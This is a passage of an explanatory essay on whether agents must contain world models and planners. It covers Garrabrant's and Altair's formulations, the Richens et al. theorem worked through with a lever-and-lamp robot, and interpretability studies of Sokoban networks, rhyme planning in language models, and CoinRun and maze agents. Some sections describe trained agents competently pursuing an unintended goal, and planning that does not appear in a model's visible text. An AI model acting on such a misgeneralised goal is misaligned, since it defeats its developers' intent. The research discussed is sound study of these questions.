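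Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system avoids the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program, called a probe, to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They infer that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to find it. The experiment supports only a narrower conclusion, because a method can miss a difference that is present in the raw numbers.

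Wei Dai's robot behaves exactly like Alexander's, although only Wei Dai's has a world model. Any measure that uses only behaviour must therefore give the two robots the same score, which is a good reason to keep examining a robot's internals as well.

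## Does success across many goals require an internal model?

A lens or a hologram easily defeats both Alexander's robot and Wei Dai's. A system that succeeded in a much wider range of situations might have to work in a particular way internally, in which case its success would be evidence of how it works.

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested one possible architecture of this kind: a program that has a world model and a goal, and searches for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He acknowledged that the question was not well specified, and mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms in a way that made the implication true, useful and faithful to the original idea. For example, defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture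 can produce would make the implication trivial.

### The giant lookup table

The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. Suppose an engineer works out what a planning robot would do in every situation it could meet and writes down the answers. She then builds a second robot that only looks up those answers. It behaves exactly like the first, but it has no goal, makes no forecasts and searches only for the right row in the table.

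Garrabrant did not accept this as a direct counterexample, because the engineer needed a planner to fill in the table. A simple program could print every possible table, including the good one, but picking it out might again require something agent-like. His fuller version of the claim therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to the observer's attention.

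This makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about the device itself. One reader raised the *Sphex* wasp, which always responds the same way to the same stimulus, and asked whether the wasp was part of a larger agent that included its ancestors. Garrabrant wanted his definition to cover evolution, but he suspected that evolution could not get far beyond the wasp's kind of behaviour without producing organisms that do their own searching.

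A similar exchange followed Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). Flint imagined a computer that waits 24 hours and then runs a prepared attack, taking over many other machines. A reader replied that hardly any computer would contain such a program unless a person had written it, so the person must be part of the explanation. Flint answered that a lump of atoms is even less likely to contain a person who plans to take over the internet. Another reader pointed out that the attack works only until someone patches the security hole, whereas a planner would look for another. This reply seems better because it concerns what the computer can do rather than where it came from.

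### Altair's version of the question

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair and colleagues (2024) tried to state the question mathematically. In their set-up, a policy receives an observation, updates its memory and acts, and the action changes the environment. They imagine running every policy in some large class across a whole class of environments, scoring each policy's overall performance and discarding the low scorers. Then they ask how much "agent structure" the remaining policies must have. The scale might run from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values.

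The environments have to be varied, or something as simple as the maze walker will pass. Even then, a lookup table would pass, so Altair and colleagues limit the length of a policy's description. If each observation is a single bit, a table needs a separate row for each of the 2²⁰ (over a million) possible sequences of 20 observations, and the number of rows doubles with each further observation. A program that computes its answers can stay short. The limit must be loose enough to allow at least an ideal agent, or no policy would perform well.

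Let *t* be how long a policy *π* runs, *δ* how far its performance falls short of the ideal, and *ℓ* the limit on its length. Altair and colleagues would like to find a function *ε* such that

struct(*π*) ≥ 1 − *ε*(*t*, *δ*, *ℓ*),

where *ε* shrinks towards 0 as the test becomes longer and more demanding. Someone who knew an AI model's size, running time and performance could then calculate the least agent structure it must have. In Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Altair's research group adds that a negative answer would also be valuable. It would mean that a system can perform reliably in many environments without being an agent, and the group expects such systems to be less dangerous.

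Nobody can prove or refute the formula yet, because "struct" has no definition. Altair and colleagues do not even call it a conjecture.

### A theorem about goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about whether an agent that can achieve many goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. This narrower question leaves out planning and values. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it, a view close to Kennaway's about thermostats.

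The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, and an agent that always sees which state it is in. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, it moves to state *s′* with a fixed probability, whatever happened earlier. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, though this may take many steps and some luck. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of approximate values for all these probabilities, which is also a world model in the sense used here.

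The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far as input. A goal may require something to happen now, in the next step or eventually, and it can combine several such requirements in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of requirements in its longest sequence.

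The agent does not have to be perfect. If the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, and the permitted shortfall *δ* is 0.25, the agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. The same *δ* must hold for every goal up to some depth. Nothing else about the agent matters, including its internal workings and its training.

### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

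The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the policy. Suppose a robot works in a room with a lever, and each pull lights a lamp with probability 0.3. The lamp goes out before the next pull. An observer who does not know the probability gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. Before pulling the lever, the robot must either ring a bell, in which case the lamp must light at most *k* times in the first 100 pulls, or blow a whistle, in which case the lamp must light more than *k* times in those pulls.

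The robot has to commit to one option with its first action. After that, it can only keep returning to the lever and pulling it, because chance decides whether the lamp lights. Its best policy is therefore to choose the likelier option at the start.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* lights | Chance of more than *k* lights | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.163 | 0.837 | Whistle |
| 29 | 0.462 | 0.538 | Whistle |
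| 30 | 0.549 | 0.451 | Bell |
| 35 | 0.884 | 0.116 | Bell |

As the observer raises *k*, a perfect agent switches from the whistle to the bell at *k* = 30. She subtracts a half, because the switch lies between 29 and 30, and divides by the number of pulls to get an estimate of 29.5/100 = 0.295. She needs only the robot's first action for each goal, so the robot never has to pull the lever. She can find the switch with about seven goals by repeatedly halving the range of *k*. Doing the same for every state, action and outcome gives her the whole model.

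An imperfect robot may choose the less likely option when the two options' chances are close. If *δ* = 0.2, it can do so only when that option's chance is at least 0.8 times the other's, which is true only at *k* = 29 and *k* = 30. It must therefore ring the bell for the first time at 29, 30 or 31. Even a robot with *δ* = 0.5 must first ring it between 28 and 32.

In general, let *p* be the true probability, *n* the number of attempts and *k*\* the value of *k* at which the agent first rings the bell. If the observer uses *k*\*/*n* as her estimate, its error is at most

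√( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(1 − *δ*)) ).

Richens and colleagues state this bound in terms of depth, which is 2*n* + 1 for these goals. For the lamp, with *n* = 100 and *δ* = 0.2, the bound is 0.051. The actual error in the example is smaller because the bound has to cover every case. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the observer needs goals with 4,200 pulls when *δ* = 0.5 and 21,000 when *δ* = 0.9. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have accurate information about its environment, provided it meets the condition for very long goals.

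Rare events are an exception. If the lamp lights only once in a thousand pulls, there is a 90% chance that it will stay dark for all 100. A perfect agent will ring the bell for every *k*, as it would if the lamp never lit. An agent that can handle goals with 100 pulls, but not much longer ones, need not have learned whether the lamp lights rarely or never.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals need not have learned any of the probabilities. Such an agent can act perfectly if it knows which action is best for each goal, even if it doesn't know how likely that action is to succeed. For example, suppose a perfect gambler may play one of two slot machines once. If she chooses the left one, we can infer that it is at least as likely to pay out as the right one, but its chance of paying out could be 1% or 99%.

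The lever robot's goals revealed more because they made it compare a frequency with a number that the observer could vary. The gambler would have to do the same if someone asked her whether the left machine would pay out more than *k* times in 100 plays.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the extraction procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent had trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. All of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked fairly well. With a maximum goal depth of 50, its average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Raising the depth from 100 to 600 made almost no difference, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned.

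The experimenters designed these agents to plan with a world model, but the extraction procedure had no access to that model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, even when the agent is less competent than the theorem requires. It does not test whether a system designed without a model would acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

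The theorem covers only agents that fully observe their environment and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

A robot that tosses a coin between the bell and the whistle succeeds half the time, whatever *k* is, because exactly one of the two options is right. The best policy succeeds at most every time, so the coin-tosser always succeeds at least half as often as the best policy. It therefore meets the standard for these goals with *δ* = 0.5 while knowing nothing about the lamp. Cifuentes requires *δ* to be below 0.5, which forces the robot to favour the likelier option when the difference is large enough. With *δ* = 0.2, it must do so once that option's chance exceeds 0.625. The bound on the error for 100 pulls rises from 0.051 to 0.081, but it still shrinks towards zero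 as the number of pulls grows.

The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even for a robot that cannot see anything. The goals set no deadline, so after its first action the robot can wander at random and will eventually pull the lever 100 times. It may achieve its goal without ever finding out. But to choose well between the bell and the whistle, it still has to know at the start how likely the lamp is to light.

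Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of what really happens. If the goals concerned only the robot's observations, and every observation were the same, a perfect robot would not need to know the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because random wandering would no longer be good enough.

These caveats also help explain which kinds of goals the original theorem depends on. In an environment of the kind it assumes, a robot that moves at random eventually visits every state, so it achieves every goal of the form "get there eventually" perfectly, without a model. It needs knowledge to choose between the bell and the whistle, because that choice amounts to a bet on how often the lamp will light. An agent that bets well on every frequency must, unsurprisingly, have information about the odds. The theorem adds a bound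 on the error and assumes nothing about how the agent arrives at its bets.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Written out in full, the goal of exactly 30 lights in 100 pulls consists of about 3 × 10²⁵ sequences connected by "or". The simpler goals have only two. For example, the robot can bet either that the lamp will light on the first pull or that it will stay dark for the first *s* pulls. A perfect robot will bet on darkness when *s* = 3, since 0.7³ = 0.343 is more than 0.3, and on light when *s* = 4, since 0.7⁴ = 0.240 is less. An observer who sees these two choices can work out that *p* is between 0.276 and 0.318. If the robot then prefers 33 dark pulls in a row to ten lights in a row, but prefers the ten lights to 34 dark pulls, the observer can narrow the range to between 0.299 and 0.303.

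### New goals and new surroundings

Both versions of the theorem are about new goals in a fixed environment. Yudkowsky's remark about changes of context concerned the opposite case, since the hologram and the lens altered the robot's surroundings while its supposed goal stayed the same. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) is closer to Yudkowsky's case. Richens and colleagues summarise it as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes what influences what.

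They argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals. Suppose that pressing a button can make a lamp and a buzzer come on at the same moment. To achieve any goal about the lamp and the buzzer, a robot needs to know only how often each combination follows a press. It doesn't need to know which one sets off the other. But if someone unscrews the bulb, it does need to know, because the buzzer will still work only if the lamp doesn't set it off.

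The thermostat is not a counterexample to the 2024 result, because a large enough set of changes would presumably include replacing its heater with a cooler, and the thermostat would fail after that change.

### Does the theorem apply to the robot?

Alexander's robot takes no goals as input, so the theorem does not cover it. One could treat it as an agent that receives goals and ignores them, but then it would not be competent enough. If it rang the bell whatever the goal, then when *k* = 0 it would succeed only if 100 pulls in a row were dark, which has a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁶. The whistle would have made success almost certain. The robot's room also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, because a ball destroyed by the laser does not reappear, so the robot can't get back to an earlier state.

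A thermostat's owner can give it a goal of a sort by turning the dial, but the dial can only set a temperature, not ask for a bet on how often something will happen. So the theorem does not refute Kennaway, and the thermostat and the maze walker remain examples of steering without a world model. The theorem is a bigger problem for Brooks's claim if he meant it to cover machines that can pursue almost any goal someone gives them.

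### Having a model and using it

Suppose an engineer writes down the lever robot's best first action for every *k* and gives this lookup table to another robot, which only looks up the answers. An observer can extract the same estimate of 0.295 from the table. If the table covered every goal up to some depth, the theorem would apply in full.

This table contains a world model in the sense used here, because someone can use it to predict what pulling the lever will do. But the robot that looks up the answers is not a consequentialist, since it makes no forecast when it chooses. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

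The difference matters when the robot receives a new kind of goal. If someone asks for exactly two lights in the next five pulls, a robot that stores the number 0.3 and can do arithmetic can calculate the chance, 0.31, and compare it with its alternatives. The robot with the table has no row for this goal and can't do the calculation, although an outsider could extract the probability from the table and do it.

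The model comes at least partly from the robot, not just from the observer. When Virgo and colleagues attributed beliefs to a thermostat, the observer had to supply the physics of the room. In the lever example, she recovers the physics from the robot's choices, although she has to assume that the robot is competent. If it is not, she may recover a false belief. Suppose a programmer modifies Wei Dai's robot to accept goals, and an observer offers it bets about how many of 100 shots at a hologram will remove the blue. Its model predicts that every shot will, so it bets on "more than *k*" until *k* reaches 100. The observer then estimates that a shot removes the blue with probability 0.995, but the true probability is 0. Richens and colleagues note that the procedure recovers an agent's own model if the agent acts on it consistently.

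Altair's limit on length suggests a way to show that a competent agent must also consult its model. A table with the right choice for every number of pulls from 1 to 100, and for every *k* from 1 up to that number, has 5,050 rows. A short program could instead store 0.3 once and calculate each choice from it. That program would consult a number that represents how the lever behaves. But the theorem of Richens and colleagues sets no limit on the length of a policy, so it does not rule out the table.

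In 2022, Wentworth had asked for an even stronger result, a proof that the world model and the search process are separate modules, each connected to the rest of the system only through a narrow interface. He wrote that behavioural equivalence "gets no credit" and that a solution could not assume an environment without hidden states. The 2025 theorem would fail both requirements, because it establishes only behavioural equivalence and assumes there are no hidden states. The 2026 extension drops that assumption but still establishes only behavioural equivalence.

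Flint argued in reply to Wentworth that the best agents need not have separate modules for modelling and planning. He described a program that starts with some plan, repeatedly samples possible world models, and uses them to improve the plan. It never stores a best model or a set of probabilities for the candidates, yet in the long run it reaches the same plan as a program that models first and plans afterwards. Each sampled model exists only briefly, so an engineer who searched the program's memory for its overall picture of the world would not find one. The program would still be a consequentialist by Yudkowsky's list, since it forecasts results and uses them to choose plans.

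Flint conceded that his program would generally need more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. Another of his examples makes this plausible. A computer sends out simple robots every day and builds more of whichever did best the day before. The robots improve slowly, and it is hard to say where the system's world model is, if it has one. To speed up the process, engineers train a program on video from the robots to predict how well a new design will do, and then search for designs with good predictions. The system now has an obvious world model and planner, which the engineers added to save time. But Flint suspected that separating the two was only one way to organise information for action, and that natural processes might not all use it.

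## Do trained neural networks plan, or only react?

Reading the blue-minimising robot's program shows that it makes no forecasts. A neural network is harder to judge, because nobody writes the rule that turns its inputs into actions. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and its developers usually don't know how it works.

In some methods, designers give the network a world model to consult, such as the rules of chess and a procedure for searching through moves. "Model-free" reinforcement learning provides no world model and just makes rewarded actions more likely. The result may be a pseudoconsequentialist, like the program that learned *Pong*. But if predicting the effects of actions helps to earn rewards, the network may develop its own world model. We can't tell which has happened from the theorems about general agents, since they show only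 that a competent agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it.

Researchers therefore look inside the network, often using probes like Rajcic and Søgaard's, which learn to read some fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

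### Planned moves in a puzzle game

Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban by model-free training. They trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, whether and from which side the player would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activations predicted this far better than similar probes given only the board. The activations therefore contained much information about the network's later moves.

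To test whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could take either. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. The researchers then shifted its activations along the short route towards the pattern for "never", and those at the start of the long route towards the pattern for setting off that way.

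| What the experimenters altered | Took the long route | Took it after random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's planned route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's planned route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers, which the experimenters altered one at a time.

Bush and colleagues also require a planner to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence that the network does this is less direct. In some levels, the plan read by the probe initially sent a box along a blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked. The plans also became more accurate when the network had to wait five steps before moving, whereas Alexander's robot would gain nothing from observing the same scene again.

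In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a network of the same design on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations sent a box in the intended direction in only 49% of cases, partly because the network tended not to make pushes that would leave the box stuck. In 82.5% of cases, the intervention worked for at least one of the three alternative directions. After the interventions stopped, the network usually formed a better plan from the new position and followed it.

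The network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching any box, although every step slightly reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it did this to gain time for computation. When they made it wait for six steps at the start of each level, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Its plans also improved faster while it was circling than at comparable moments in other games.

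### How the network makes its plan

A probe can show that a network contains a plan, but not how the network forms it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process in the network's weights. Path channels are sets of numbers in the network, laid out like the board. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Resetting the 59 path channels at each step, so that they could not carry a plan forward, lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for resetting the 37 other channels.

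Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two squares right to reach its target. The network starts with high numbers next to the box and next to the target. Its weights then extend the route forwards from the box and backwards from the target, one or more squares at a time, until the two parts meet. If the route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back from the wall along the route and erase it. If the same box has two possible routes, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

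These weights store where a push in each direction would take a box, including pushes on routes the network abandons. They are therefore a partial world model in the sense used here, covering only Sokoban. The designers did not build this model in, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of weights in four more networks they trained separately.

The network may also rank outcomes, but this is less certain. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number representing the value of each plan and failed to find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. In 2025, they argued that the numbers in the path channels act as rough values, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network follows the paths with higher numbers. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning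 a trained system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning.

The paper's own results show how rough these values are. Training penalized the network for every step, but the path channels do not record how long a route is. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the experimenters used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network does forecast, search and act on the result, but its ranking is partly a side effect of how fast routes grow. It is reasonable to call it a consequentialist about Sokoban, though it ranks its options more crudely than a chess program does.

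In an earlier study, from 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without using the program's usual search. They found that the network represented good future moves and that its choice of the current move depended on those representations. Bush and colleagues describe this as evidence of look-ahead, but not of a wider ability to plan.

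### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is trained to predict the next token, so it might write a line of verse without planning how the line will end. Many models now write a plan in words before they answer, and anyone can read it. It is harder to find out whether they also plan in ways that don't appear in the text.

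In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activations, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the ending also changed to fit it. In 25 other poems, adding the activations for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found such planned words in only about half the poems they studied.

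*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turns this example into a two-part definition of planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. Forward planning alone could just be remembering what to rhyme with, so backward planning is better evidence that the model works towards an end.

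In the simplest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", the model must already represent the next word, "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), only the largest chose "an" reliably, and the two smallest always chose "a". Removing the activations for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those activations made them better at it.

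The results for rhymes were different. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the representation of the rhyming sound, the larger Qwen-3 models ended the line with the new sound about 40% of the time. But the words before the ending made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. The models seemed to write most of the line without a plan, then refer back to the first line near the end.

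### Why the rhyme studies disagree

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and called implicit planning a universal mechanism. By changing activations at the end of the first line of a couplet, they could change the rhyme in the second. For example, Gemma2 9B's second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

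Each model also received the second lines it had written, with the first line removed and the last word missing. The models filled in a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words led towards that rhyme. This is some evidence of backward planning, but a model that improvised until a rhyming word happened to fit, and then ended the line, might also pass this test.

It also matters where the experimenter changes the activations. A change at the last word of the first line may only alter which word the model rhymes with when it later attends to that position. The line break is a better place to look for a plan the model has already formed.

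Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places. In the largest models of all three families they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines took the other poem's rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, but replacing the activations at the rhyming word itself worked well. Those two models carried the information at the line break but did not use it there.

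The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of poems, with an error range of 48% to 78%. The experiment also measured only the rhyme, not the words leading up to it, so it does not show that even Gemma writes towards a chosen ending. Together, the studies are good evidence that language models sometimes prepare for a word they have not yet written. The evidence that they shape a whole line around that word is strong for a few examples from Claude but weak for the open models. Larger models may plan more, since Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning increased with model size.

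### A wrong goal or no goal?

A network can perform well in training and still fail like Alexander's robot when its surroundings change. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and often missed the coin.

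Langosco and colleagues took this as a case of an agent keeping its abilities but pursuing the wrong goal. The agents got past obstacles in levels they had never seen, so in Soares's behaviourist sense they wanted to reach the end. But an agent with a fixed habit of running right and jumping over whatever was in the way would have behaved the same way. Testing the agents on a level that ended on the left would help distinguish these explanations. We would have more reason to attribute the goal of reaching the end to an agent that turned round than to one that ran into the right-hand wall. The original result shows that the agents were not reliably aiming at the coin, but it doesn't settle whether they planned to reach any destination.

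Langosco's group trained a network to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese that was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often draw the mouse towards a square of their choice by editing a few activations, or even just one.

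This is evidence of a goal of some kind, because the same machinery took the mouse to a different place when the stored position changed. The thermostat's dial works in a similar way. But the control was only partial, since the mouse still tended to go to the corner and the network stored the cheese's position in several places. The mouse had at least two targets, and its position in the maze affected which one it went for, so "the wrong goal" and "no goal" are both too simple as descriptions of this network. Editing the target also doesn't show how the network finds a route to it. The later Sokoban work provides stronger evidence on that point, because it identifies the steps of the route and the weights that build it.

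### Clean and messy goal-directedness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a system's goal-directedness "clean" when the goal is separate from the machinery that works out how to achieve it, so that one could replace the goal without changing the world model or the planner. The chess program whose scores a programmer can reverse is clean in this sense.

A system with messy goal-directedness, such as a person, mixes goals, habits and rules of thumb. A man may want to lose weight and plan his meals carefully, but still eat a biscuit whenever he passes the tin. No single part of his brain need contain the goal of losing weight, and changing that goal might not change his biscuit habit.

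The maze network is a messy case because its tendency to head towards the corner competes with its tendency to head towards the cheese. The Sokoban network is a cleaner case because researchers can read its plan directly. However, they can't change its preference for short routes without interfering with the planner, because that preference comes from the speed at which routes grow.

Carlsmith was interested in what training can easily change. If a system is clean, a small change to the part that holds the goal could redirect all its abilities toward a new goal. In a messy system, training might have to alter many habits separately. In unfamiliar surroundings, a clean planner with a wrong goal will pursue that goal competently, whereas a messy system may pursue it in some settings and fall back on habits in others.

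### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) proposes a measure that separates these explanations by comparing a model's score with the score its abilities would allow. Suppose a model would score 20 points by acting at random and 80 by fully using its abilities. If it scores 50, it has achieved half of the possible improvement over acting at random.

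Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks, and most were not fully goal-directed by this measure. The method improves on counting successes, because a weak model that makes full use of its abilities can score higher than a strong one that does not. It still measures behaviour towards a goal set by the experimenter, so a low score could mean the model was pursuing a different goal.

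*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests of an agent with probes. The agent performed well when its surroundings changed in ways that left the task equally hard, and when it had to achieve one thing in order to achieve another. It therefore handles a change of context much better than Alexander's robot does. But it did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant things that looked like goals could still distract it.

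### Are the mistakes consistent?

If a system is competently pursuing the wrong goal, one would expect its mistakes to have a pattern. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks for such patterns by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same way every time, and variance is the tendency to give different answers on different attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

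Three hypothetical robots fire at the same mark. The first always hits 3 cm to the right, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its error is 9. Its error-incoherence is 0. The second hits 3 cm to the left half the time and 3 cm to the right the other half, so its bias is 0, its variance is 9 and its error is 9. Its error-incoherence is 1. The third hits 1 cm to the right half the time and 5 cm to the right the other half, so its bias is 3, its variance is 4 and its error is 13. Its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

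*The Hot Mess of AI* takes its name from a theory Jascha Sohl-Dickstein put forward in 2023, that as things become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to be less coherent and harder to describe by a single goal. The paper supports part of this theory with results from an artificial test environment, in which variance accounted for a growing share of the error as the models got larger. If the same holds for powerful AI systems, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong aim.

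Consistency is a poor test of whether a system has a goal, though. Alexander's robot doesn't plan, but it fires at the hologram on every visit, so its mistakes have no variance. Conversely, an archer who wants to hit the target may miss on a different side with every arrow on a gusty day.
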